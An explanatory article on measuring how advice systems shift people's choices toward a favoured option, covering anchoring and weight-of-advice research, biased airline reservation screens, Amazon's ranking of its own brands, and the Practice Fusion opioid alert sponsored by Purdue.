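# Measuring directional drift in human decisions made with AI advice

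## Advice, anchoring and how a shift in choices is measured

Directional drift is a sustained average shift in people's choices toward one particular option when they decide with the help of an advice system. Such systems include ranked lists on travel sites, alerts in doctors' software and chatbots. The deployer is the company or body that provides the system to users and sets its instructions. The usual worry is that users too often choose the favoured option, which is the one that benefits the deployer or a sponsor. Work on the subject draws on the statistics of randomized trials and on experimental psychology, where researchers have studied since the 1970s how a suggested number influences judgment.

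Good advice changes decisions too, as when a driver takes a shorter route suggested by a navigation app. A change in choices after people get advice is therefore not enough to show steering, which means moving choices toward what the adviser wants rather than what serves the user (people dispute exactly where that boundary runs). An evaluator can name the favoured option before looking at any data, pick a neutral comparator, such as no advice or the same advice without the commercial interest, and measure how far choices shift toward that option relative to the comparator.

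The size of a measured shift depends heavily on the comparator. Suppose 50% of customers pick a certain insurance plan without advice, 58% pick it after disinterested advice, and 63% pick it after advice from a system whose owner earns a commission on it. The shift is 13 points relative to no advice but 5 points relative to disinterested advice, and only those 5 points are attributable to the commission.

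### The pull of an arbitrary number

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which the "advice" was a random number. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

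A first number or suggestion biases later judgment toward it, even when it carries no information. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few terms and then adjust the result too little.

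The wheel gives an unusually clean measurement because its number had nothing to do with the question. Participants had no good reason to move toward it, so the whole 20-point gap between the groups counts as unwarranted influence. Dividing that gap by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives about 0.36, so each extra point on the wheel went with roughly a third of a point in the answer. But Tversky and Kahneman give no estimate from people who saw no number, so the 20-point gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups doesn't show how far either group moved from the answer it would have given without an anchor.

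### From first estimate to final estimate

Real advice usually carries some information, and psychologists study how people use it with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) gives a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The standard measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

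weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first guesses 100, hears 140 from the adviser and settles on 120, the weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

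*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be a little lower, because there were signs that studies with low weights go unpublished. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates tends to be more accurate than one alone. By that standard, people give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes anchoring as one proposed reason, in which people hold on to their own first estimate and adjust too little from it.

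The description of the adviser had the largest effect on the weight participants gave to advice. They moved 48% of the way to the advice when the description suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. Bailey and colleagues could not test the advice's actual accuracy in the same way, because they could code it for only 35% of their results. The finding is slightly uncomfortable for work on drift because the deployer usually writes the description.

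### Why the weight has no direction

The weight is 0.5 both for the person who went from 100 to 120 on hearing 140 and for a person who went from 100 to 80 on hearing 60. It measures how much people listen to advice, which an honest adviser wants them to do. Any consistent shift in one direction has to come from the advice itself.

Solving the formula for the final estimate, with w for the weight, gives a weighted average:

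final = (1 − w) × first + w × advice

Now compare two versions of the same adviser. One gives neutral advice N. The other gives N + b, where b is a constant the adviser adds for its own benefit, as a resale site might do by quoting every "fair price" 20 dollars too high. Subtracting one final estimate from the other leaves

w × (N + b) − w × N = w × b

The first estimate and the neutral advice both cancel out of the difference. With a first estimate of 100, neutral advice of 110 and a weight of 0.4, the person ends at 104. If the advice is 20 higher, the person ends at 112. The difference is 8, or 0.4 × 20. Across many people, the average decision moves by the average weight times b, the amount added to the advice. Individual errors tend to cancel in a large crowd, but this shift does not, because everyone's advice is shifted by the same amount.

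An adviser who knows w can compensate for it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who wants the final decision to land on a target, which may be the truth or an institution's own objective. When the adviser is the only source, their solution is to overshoot by advising the person's first estimate plus 1/w times the distance from that estimate to the target. If a person starts at 100 and has a weight of 0.5, an adviser aiming at 120 would advise 140. Discounting advice therefore doesn't protect people from an adviser who has measured how much they discount it. The formula is the same whether 120 is the right answer or just the profitable one, so the evaluator needs an outside comparator.

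All this rests on the assumption that w stays the same when b is added, and there are reasons to doubt it. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, cite psychological research in which people heavily discount advice that lies far from their own opinion. If the weight falls from w₀ to w₁ once the adviser adds b, the shift becomes

w₁ × b + (w₁ − w₀) × (N − first)

In the example above, if the weight on advice falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the shift falls from 8 to 6 − 1, or 5. The 1 is subtracted because people who trust the adviser less also take in less of the informative part of its advice. A crude lean can therefore move people less than a modest one, so an evaluator should test several sizes of b rather than scale up the effect of a small one to predict the effect of a large one.

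### What cutting the ratio hides

The ratio can become extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, hears 101 and settles on 105 gets a weight of 5. Researchers therefore often drop cases with small gaps, then set any remaining ratios below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. These problems may affect only a small share of the weights. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 4.64% of the weights were missing because the advice equalled the first estimate, and the researchers set another 4.17% to 0 or 1.

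Bailey and colleagues point out that counting every move away from the advice as zero biases the average weight upward, though they think the problem is generally small. This is tolerable in a study of how much people listen. In a study of drift the bias may not be small, because advice with an interest behind it might make people recoil. Suppose half the users have a weight of 0.4 and the other half, suspicious of the adviser, have a weight of −0.4. The true average is 0, and the average decision has not drifted. Setting the negative weights to zero raises the average to 0.2, and the evaluator reports a drift that did not happen.

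Dropping small gaps creates a different problem because it removes people whose first estimate was already near the advice. If the advice leans toward the favoured option, those people leaned that way to begin with, and the weight then describes only everyone else. Comparing average final decisions between groups is safer than using the ratio because it requires no division or exclusions.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* also relays a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that an average weight can make it look as if everyone compromises when people in fact use several different strategies. There is good evidence that they do. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, asked crowdworkers to date paintings, recognise cities, spot sarcasm and guess incomes, and showed them advice labelled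 as human or AI. Depending on the task and the label, participants changed only 34% to 54.5% of their answers by more than a small fraction of the scale. The formula w × b still gives the right average when people use different strategies, but a weight of 0.4 might mean that everyone moved partway towards the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it completely and account for all of the drift.

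### Two recent measurements

Liu and Sinchaisri tested their model with a forecasting game in which 69 participants, working on a university course assignment, played city managers. In each round they forecast a number, such as applications to a municipal grant program, saw advice, and forecast again. The labels attributed the advice to the city's own system (enterprise AI), an outside assistant (personal AI) or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers beforehand. They summarised the rounds with a single source in two ways:

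| Label on the advice | One weight fitted to all rounds | Weights averaged across people |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The order reverses from one column to the other. A lean of 10 units in the enterprise advice would shift forecasts by 6.5 units on the fitted weights and by 3.8 on the averaged weights. The averaged weights leave out gaps under five units and limit the ratios to 0–1, but this hardly matters here because other cleaning rules moved none of the averages by more than about 0.02. The columns differ because the fitted weight counts each round in proportion to its squared gap, which gives the most influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. People must have given the enterprise advice more weight in those rounds. That conflicts with the research on distant advice that Lu and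 colleagues cite, perhaps because forecasters who started far off knew they were guessing. The plain average is the better choice for w × b, since b adds the same amount to everybody's advice. Still, the weight varies so much with distance that treating w as a constant is risky.

These results can't be used to rank the three sources, because every participant met them in the same order and on different tasks. A difference between labels could therefore be a difference between tasks. The uncertainty is also wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the fitted enterprise weight).

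When participants in the game saw both AI recommendations at once, the fitted weights were 0.37 on enterprise AI, 0.28 on personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast, so a second adviser reduces the effect of the first one's lean. When participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it in about half of the rounds with four-character codes, but in only a fifth of those with ten-character codes and an eight-second limit. Because advice has no effect on people who don't see it, the drift in a whole population of users is the share who see the advice, times the weight they give it, times its lean.

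The second measurement comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system's prediction on screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers then fitted the final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The weight was 0.44 on the AI's prediction and 0.55 on the expert's first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

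Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, which is only partly right if anchoring means the pull of a number whether or not it is informative. The AI was often correct, and the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had its advice and no time pressure. Some of the 0.44 is therefore sensible use of good advice. The results in the appendix are more telling. The weight on the AI's prediction was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and still 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could apparently tell better advice from worse to some extent, but the worse advice still influenced them.

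Even those figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group judged the images twice without AI. An expert who misjudged an image the first time will often come closer to the truth two weeks later without help. A decent AI prediction also lies near the truth, so the fitted weights include that movement as AI influence. The same effect would produce part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30, since advice counted as better when the expert's first estimate had been further off than the advice. The wheel of fortune does not have this problem, because its numbers are unrelated to the truth.

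### Choices instead of estimates

Most cases of commercial interest concern choices, and there is no halfway point between two flights or two drugs. The weight of advice has no direct equivalent there, and the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues leaves such decisions out. The measure for choices is simpler:

drift = share picking the favoured option − share picking it under the neutral comparator

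A shift in estimates changes choices only when the estimates are near a decision threshold. In the pathology experiment, the threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. At a weight of 0.44, an AI that read 10 points too high would raise the average estimate by 4.4 points. That would change the decision only for images where the expert would otherwise have estimated between 20.6% and 25%. The number of decisions changed by the same shift could therefore vary widely between hospitals, depending on how many of their cases fall in that range.

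The difference in shares is also a net figure. In 67 of 560 assessments, Rosbach and colleagues' experts crossed the threshold to side with the AI against their own first judgment. They went from wrong to right in 29 of those cases and from right to wrong in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). The net change of nine extra errors gives little idea of how many decisions the AI changed. Likewise, if a system with a stake in the outcome moves 12% of users toward the favoured option and 7% away from it, the measured drift is 5 points.

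How many people does it take to see such a shift? The standard calculation fixes two risks. A two-sided 5% test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no drift, and 80% power means the test detects a real drift of the stated size four times in five. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. When about half of people would pick the favoured option anyway, the number needed in each group for a drift of d is roughly

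(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d²

For a 10-point shift (d = 0.10), the formula gives about 392 people per group. For a 2-point shift it gives about 9,800, because a shift one fifth as large needs 25 times as many people. A 2-point shift can still matter to a deployer, since over a million decisions it comes to 20,000 sales. A null result from a small trial is weak evidence that there was no shift. With 70 people per group, the smallest shift a trial could reliably detect is about 24 points.

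These are counts of people, and many decisions from the same person do not substitute for many people. Liu and Sinchaisri's 69 participants made 2,208 forecasts in the main rounds. If those had been choices, and any two choices by the same person had a correlation of even 0.1, they would carry about as much information as one choice from each of 540 people.

### Lean, following and drift

Published evaluations measure three quantities that readers easily confuse. The lean of the advice is how far it tilts toward the favoured option, whether or not anyone acts on it; for estimates, the lean is b. How far people follow the advice is w. The drift is the resulting shift in their decisions, w × b.

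The same multiplication works for a choice between two options. Suppose an assistant recommends the favoured plan 80% of the time and a neutral version would recommend it 50% of the time, a lean of 30 points. If users are 30 points more likely to pick that plan when the assistant recommends it than when it recommends the rival, the drift is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 points. Measuring drift requires a comparison of people's actual choices. An audit of only a chatbot's answers measures the lean and can't establish that anyone's choice changed. Judge-advisor experiments with preset numbers measure following, so their results aren't evidence that any real system leans.

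A hidden lean in advice can also be meant to help the user. In one part of their game, Liu and Sinchaisri distorted the enterprise advice without telling participants. They placed it as far on one side of the true answer as the personal AI's advice was on the other, so that the two errors would cancel. The average final error was 24.9 with the distorted advice and 30.3 with the plain advice, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 better to 4.5 worse, so the distortion may not have helped.

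Two kinds of randomized trial can measure drift. A provision-randomized trial randomly assigns people to see advice or not, so the difference in choices between the groups is the effect of having the advice, including any useful information in it. A content-randomized trial gives everyone advice but randomly assigns which option it favours, so the difference is the effect of favouring one option over another. Either trial can run for a single session or for months, but a single session will miss an effect that grows with use.

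Lu and colleagues used elements of both. They had 428 online workers judge, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They randomized whether a worker also saw a second opinion from a peer and how often that opinion agreed with the AI. Workers who saw second opinions followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Vodrahalli and colleagues randomized the content of the advice more finely, shifting it by a fifth of the scale toward the correct answer in a quarter of cases and away from it in another quarter. They did this mainly to vary the advice and lower its accuracy.

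A content-randomized trial with only two opposite pushes lacks a neutral baseline, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment did. If 60% of people pick an option when the advice favours it and 44% pick it when the advice favours the rival, the difference is 16 points. A third group with neutral advice would show how much each push contributes. If 50% of that group pick the option, the push toward it accounts for 10 points and the push away from it for 6.

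## Airline booking screens that listed the owner's flights first

By the mid-1980s, travel agents used computer reservation systems to book more than half of US airline tickets by revenue. Airlines owned five of the six systems. Measured by revenue, American Airlines' Sabre served 43% of travel agencies and United Airlines' Apollo served 27%, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), a federal appeals court ruling on United's challenge to new rules for these systems. Each system also listed rival airlines' flights, because few agencies had more than one system and agents had little use for one that left rivals out. The airline that owned the system was the deployer, and its own flights were the favoured option. The travel agent read the screen, but the traveller who took the flight usually never saw it.

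### A thirty-minute penalty

An owner could favor its own flights without putting anything false on the screen. In the court's hypothetical example, a customer wants to leave Denver for New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to rival flights, so Frontier's ranks as if it left at 12:30, and United's appears first. The screen still shows the real departure times, and a reasonably alert agent can see which flight is closer to noon.

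The advice leans toward the owner's flights by those 30 minutes. The penalty reverses the order only when the rival's flight fits the request better by less than half an hour. If United's flight left at 12:35, Frontier's would stay on top. The same penalty would therefore change the order more often on a busy route, where departures are close together, than on a quiet one.

Limited screen space added to the effect. According to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), a screen held about seven lines, and the agent had to call up another screen to see more. A penalty could push a more convenient flight off the first screen, and an agent whose customer was flexible about departure time might never look further. The court thought the advantage seemed small, but it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in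 extra revenue.

### What the top line was worth

Agents booked the first flight on the list more often than any other. According to the Department of Transportation, this was partly because the first flight was likely to be the one that best met the customer's needs, and partly because agents favored a flight merely for being first. Only the second reason is an effect of position, and booking counts alone aren't enough to separate the two. If the top flight gets 50% of bookings and the next one 20%, some of that 30-point gap would exist even on a fair screen.

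The best-known early figure measures more than the effect of listing order. A 1983 analysis for United concluded that giving an agency United's Apollo system, rather than a competing airline's, raised United's revenue by 13%. A consulting firm working for 11 rival airlines later cited this figure to argue that United and American were making excessive profits from their systems. Congress asked its auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) to investigate the dispute, and GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) sets out both sides.

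United objected that the 13% combined the extra tickets an agency sold once it had Apollo with the revenue United would have lost if the agency had taken a rival's system. United wanted to count only the extra tickets, which lowered the figure to about 6.6%. The 13% compares two screens biased in opposite directions, with no neutral baseline. An airline deciding whether to compete for an agency's business would want the 13%, because losing the agency means facing a screen that favors a rival. The lower figure is probably closer to how far Apollo moved bookings relative to a neutral screen.

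The estimates of profit were even further apart. The consultants assumed that a 1984 ban on biased screens had removed half of the extra revenue and that 40% of such revenue became profit. They estimated more than half a billion dollars in profit for each of the two airlines over 1978–90. United assumed that the ban had removed all of the extra revenue and that only 10% became profit, and estimated roughly $42 million. GAO agreed with United that the consultants had also counted some revenue twice, because they applied the 13% to sales that already included the gain. If an agency's sales had risen from $100,000 to $113,000, they would have put the gain at 13% of $113,000, or $14,690, instead of $13,000.

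GAO concluded that the evidence was too weak to determine the size of the effect. The figures for the years before the ban were based on selected booking data, and the figures for later years were arbitrary adjustments of those earlier figures. GAO recommended a study of individual travel agents who used different systems.

Comparing United's share of bookings at Apollo agencies with its share at other agencies doesn't isolate the effect of the biased screen, because agencies chose their systems. An agency in a city where United flies often is more likely to pick Apollo, and would sell many United tickets on any screen. Researchers can account for this by comparing the gap before and after the ban on biased screens. Suppose United had 40% of bookings at Apollo agencies and 28% at comparable agencies with other systems before the ban, and 35% and 28% afterwards. The gap falls from 12 points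 to 7. The 5-point drop is a fair estimate of the effect of the biased screen, provided nothing else changed for only one of the groups. The remaining 7 points must have other causes.

GAO told Congress in 1988 that the Department of Transportation had found owners still earning substantial extra revenue after the ban and had attributed it to a "halo effect". The Department of Transportation's *Study of Airline Computer Reservation Systems* (1988) uses that term for the extra passenger revenue an owner gets from its affiliation with travel agents. An agent who works with United's equipment all day may think of United first. A good deal of the 13% therefore probably had nothing to do with the order of the list.

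Fisher and Neels (1990) took an econometric approach in *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems*, concentrating on the years before the ban. Such an estimate must statistically separate the effect of a flight's position on the screen from the effect of its quality, so it depends on how well the data describe what makes a flight attractive. Like the figures GAO reviewed, the work came out of a dispute in which the parties had a financial stake in the answer, an antitrust suit that Continental Airlines brought against American and United.

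### Rules that named no airline

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the federal airline regulator, issued the ban in 1984. Its main rule prohibited systems from selecting or ranking flights based on which airline operated them. The rule covered only each system's principal display, so some owners added biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation, which took over the Board's work, got the owners to agree to stop and then prohibited biased secondary displays in 1992.

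The ban also left owners free to choose criteria that named no airline but suited their own networks. United and American ran hub-and-spoke networks, in which passengers change planes at a large central airport. Such an airline gains when the list favours "on-line" connections, where both flights are on the same airline, over "interline" connections, where the passenger changes airlines.

Frontier complained about how Apollo ranked connections at Denver, a United hub. A commuter airline flew turboprops there under United's code, and Apollo treated a connection from one of these to a United flight as on-line. It treated a connection from a Frontier jet to the same United flight as interline and listed it lower. Another small carrier, Reno Air, described an Apollo search for flights from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m. Apollo listed seventeen on-line connections before a connection between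 American and Reno Air that arrived earlier than all of them, and more than four hours earlier than nine of them. With seven lines to a screen, the American and Reno Air connection appeared on the third screen at best.

A second complaint concerned single-plane flights, which may stop but don't require a change of aircraft. Apollo relied heavily on displacement time, the gap between the requested departure time and the flight's. It ignored elapsed time, the length of the journey, when selecting flights to show. Suppose a traveller asks to leave at 9:00. A connection leaves at 9:05 and takes seven hours, while a single-plane flight with one stop leaves at 9:40 and takes four. Ranking by displacement time puts the connection first, although it arrives almost two and a half hours later.

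Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which didn't run hub-and-spoke networks, said the method cost them business. Alaska put its potential loss at $15 million a year. These were the complainants' own estimates, and the Department of Transportation added "if accurate" when it relied on them. The travel agents' trade association supported the complaint and said agents shouldn't have to search five screens to find a faster single-plane flight.

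United replied that travellers care about departure times and that some connections are faster than some single-plane flights. Both points are true, which makes this kind of favouritism hard to prove. Travellers also generally prefer on-line connections, so an owner can defend a criterion that favours its own flights as something customers want. On connections, the Department pointed out that an airline normally coordinates its own flights to keep layovers short, so a list ranked by elapsed time will usually put on-line connections first anyway. An extra preference for them matters most when an interline connection would have ranked higher on its merits.

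Documents can sometimes show why an owner wants a criterion. American once asked regulators to reduce the use of elapsed time in other companies' systems. Its internal documents showed that elapsed time tended to give American's flights a worse position.

### The 1997 rules and the one that waited

The Department of Transportation adopted two further rules in 1997. The first required every system to offer at least one display that ranked on-line and interline connections by the same criteria. This display did not have to be the default, but it had to be as easy to use as any other. The second required each display either to use elapsed time as a significant factor in selecting flights or to rank single-plane flights above connections.

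Opponents argued that competition made such rules unnecessary, since a system with poor displays would lose travel agencies as customers. Apollo's distributor added that agents could get a different display with a few keystrokes. The Department of Transportation answered that agents often lacked the time to do that, and that owners wanted their flights listed first because agents often accepted the order they were given. Apollo's displays had also stayed in use for three years after the Department first questioned them.

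A third proposal would have required display criteria to be rationally related to consumer preferences. The Department planned to enforce it only where the display was likely to mislead a significant number of consumers by listing the services that suited them best below clearly inferior ones, and the criteria looked designed to help the owner. Several airlines and systems, including some airlines that owned no system, called the proposal too vague, and the Department deferred it to a wider review. The two rules it adopted were easier to apply, but each dealt with a trick that was already known.

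The display rules ended on July 31, 2004. The US airlines had sold their systems by then, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), but the department still saw a risk that the systems would sell favourable positions to airlines, much as some chat assistants now carry sponsored placements. The Department of Justice thought that the rules against bias appeared to have worked and that bias would probably occur without them. The rules do seem to have worked against the crude penalties of the early 1980s, but less well against criteria that looked neutral, which regulators were still correcting 13 years after the ban.

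An inspector who read Apollo's criteria after 1984 could have found no use of carrier identity and passed the system. To find a lean toward the owner's flights, an evaluator has to run searches and examine the results. One practical check uses dominated options, which are worse than another option in at least one respect that matters and better in none. The evaluator collects pairs in which a rival's flight dominates the owner's and counts how often the owner's still ranks higher. A careless algorithm will make such mistakes too, so the evaluator also counts how often a rival's dominated flight ranks above the owner's. If the owner's inferior flight comes first in 30 of 100 pairs and a rival's inferior flight comes first in 10 of 100, the list leans toward the owner by 20 percentage points. This difference doesn't prove that anyone intended the lean, and the check leaves out the many pairs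 in which each flight has some advantage.

### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

A browser extension lets outsiders audit a ranking, and even change it, without the company's cooperation. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) used one in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* to study Amazon, which sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products. In 2023 they recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the US through Facebook advertisements and asked them to install Webmunk, an extension that recorded the pages they saw.

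The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group saw Amazon's normal pages. In the second group, the extension hid Amazon's brands and closed the gaps on the page. In the third, it hid an equal number of products at random, to show whether any effect came from having fewer products. Participants then added products from six categories, such as batteries and paper towels, to a wishlist. They had a reason to choose carefully, because one in three received a product from their list plus whatever was left of $50. The main analysis covers 1,579 people.

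Amazon's brands made up 9% of choices in the control group, 10% in the random-hiding group and 2% in the group where the extension hid them (some people still reached them through old orders, for example). The drop shows that the hiding worked, but it doesn't measure drift from favourable ranking, because the extension hid the brands rather than listing them in neutral positions. Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but far fewer reviews, and they didn't spend more time searching.

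Hiding products also helped separate the effect of position from that of quality. When the extension removed a product, those below it moved up regardless of their quality. Farronato and colleagues could therefore fit a model of choice with two positions for each product, the one Amazon had assigned and the one the shopper saw. The assigned position reflects quality that the other data miss, and the seen position captures the effect of placement. The coefficients on the logarithm of position were almost equal, at −0.58 for the assigned position and −0.59 for the seen one, so about half of the apparent advantage of a high position came from quality.

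The model uses the logarithm of the slot number plus one. Moving a product from slot 9 to slot 4 halves that sum from 10 to 5, which multiplies the odds that a shopper picks it over any given alternative by 2^0.59, or about 1.5. Comparing products with the same visible features that Amazon had placed fourth and ninth would instead give 2^1.17, or about 2.2. The experiment's estimate of 1.5 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 1.9.

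Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had already found this in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, using data from a browser extension. In the new data, the advantage was about six slots among products with the same visible features, and still about five after they adjusted for the hidden quality that their model could estimate.

These figures give a rough idea of the drift. If all of Amazon's brands moved from slot 10 to slot 16, the model's odds of their being chosen would be multiplied by (11/17)^0.59, or about 0.77, and their share of choices would fall from 9.4% to about 7.4%. The favourable ranking would then account for about 2 points of drift. If the brands started in slot 2 and moved to slot 8, it would account for about 4 points.

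Farronato and colleagues estimated how the higher position affected shoppers by simulating a move of Amazon's brands down six slots. Consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, fell by 0.3%. Removing the brands altogether lowered it by 5.4% (later revised to 5.5%), compared with 3.0% for removing the same number of products at random. They attribute this to some shoppers particularly liking Amazon's brands and benefiting from finding them quickly. A ranking can therefore favour its owner and shift choices without making the average shopper worse off.

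That conclusion is less secure than the experimental results. The model's average price sensitivity comes from survey estimates of sellers' profit margins, because the experiment did not vary prices. The model also leaves out long-run effects, such as rival sellers giving up or improving their products. Fradkin has worked at Amazon since August 2025, though the research was complete by then. The demotion was only simulated. An extension that can hide products could presumably also move them down the page, and randomizing that would measure the drift directly.

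## An opioid maker's alert inside medical records software

The airlines designed booking screens that favoured their own flights, while Practice Fusion, a San Francisco software company, sold that kind of advantage to an outside sponsor. It gave doctors free medical records software and charged drug companies for alerts, messages that appear while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggest, for example, a test or a treatment plan. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the software showed a set of alerts about pain sponsored by a maker of extended-release opioids. These drugs act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release opioids.

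Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true when prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges. Prosecutors did not name the sponsor at first, but later that year Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

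### What Purdue paid for

In 2013 Purdue and Practice Fusion discussed using the software to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but they dropped the idea. By March 2015 Purdue was concerned that doctors had become wary of high doses and that the average dose of its leading drug was falling. Practice Fusion pitched an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking immediate-release opioids.

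A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The company calculated a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. The employee told colleagues to leave the return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

The contract took effect in March 2016. Purdue paid $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for a study of past data, or $959,700 in total. Officially, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. But a recap of the first design call defined success as "APPROPRIATELY" increasing prescriptions for Purdue's drugs. In May, a Practice Fusion employee noted that Purdue's staff kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

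### Three alerts and a treatment menu

The program went live on July 6, 2016, with three alerts:

- One prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
- One suggested a Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about how bad the pain is and how it affects the patient's life. It appeared for patients with a chronic pain diagnosis, or with at least two scores of 4 or more in the previous three months.
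- One called for a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported a score of 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed inventory.

The doctor could fill in the follow-up plan from a drop-down menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a pain specialist. One entry was "Opioid Therapy", with short-acting and long-acting/extended-release versions listed in brackets. Purdue's director of electronic marketing had asked for the plan to include extended-release opioids. The Practice Fusion medical officer who approved the change had no experience prescribing them.

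The menu offered those drugs to patients who, by the medical standards of the time, should not have received them. Purdue's leading product was approved only for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment when the alternatives were inadequate. In a March 2016 guideline, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and, if they did start a patient on opioids, to begin with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but did not build in its recommendations.

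### Why an even-looking menu can lean

The menu listed its nine entries alphabetically, with opioids sixth, so an evaluator checking for favourable placement, as on the airline screens, would have found none. The menu also named no brand, but Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so most of any growth in that market would go to Purdue.

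The sponsored menu's lean towards opioids is visible when the neutral comparator is a menu that follows the guidelines. For a patient with moderate pain who has never taken opioids, such a menu would leave out extended-release opioids. The sponsored menu listed them as an equal option alongside physical therapy. Presenting a worse option as equal favours it, and a doctor may well take its presence on the menu as a sign that it suits that particular patient.

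The alert's questions also favored opioids, directing the doctor's attention to how much pain the patient was in and leaving out the risk of addiction. The designers had taken most of their list of treatments from a medical journal article on opioid abuse, added opioids to it, and left out the article's safeguards, such as screening for substance-use disorders. *Dark Patterns, Electronic Medical Records, and the Opioid Epidemic* (2021) classes the alert as a dark pattern, an interface that exploits cognitive biases so that users make decisions that suit a third party.

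A lean like this can be profitable even if it changes very few decisions. By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared to 97,000 healthcare providers during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. The 2,777 extra patients in the sales model are one in every 2,700 of those patients. A reviewer who sat in on a thousand visits would probably have seen no effect. By spring 2019, the alerts had fired about 230 million times.

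### The shift that Practice Fusion reported

In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release towards extended-release opioids since the launch. The company was comparing prescribing over time, and opioid prescribing was changing anyway, partly because the new federal guideline had come out less than four months before the alert went live. The company also presented the shift as a change in relative shares, which can rise without any additional prescriptions. If doctors go from 100 extended-release and 900 immediate-release prescriptions to 95 and 760, the extended-release share rises from 10% to 11.1% even though both numbers have fallen.

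*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) shows how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Li and Zhou used records from Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, to follow 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion and a larger group of doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table gives the average number of long-acting (extended-release) opioid claims per doctor per year.

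| Doctors' software | 2013–15 | 2016–18 (alert running) | 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other software | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

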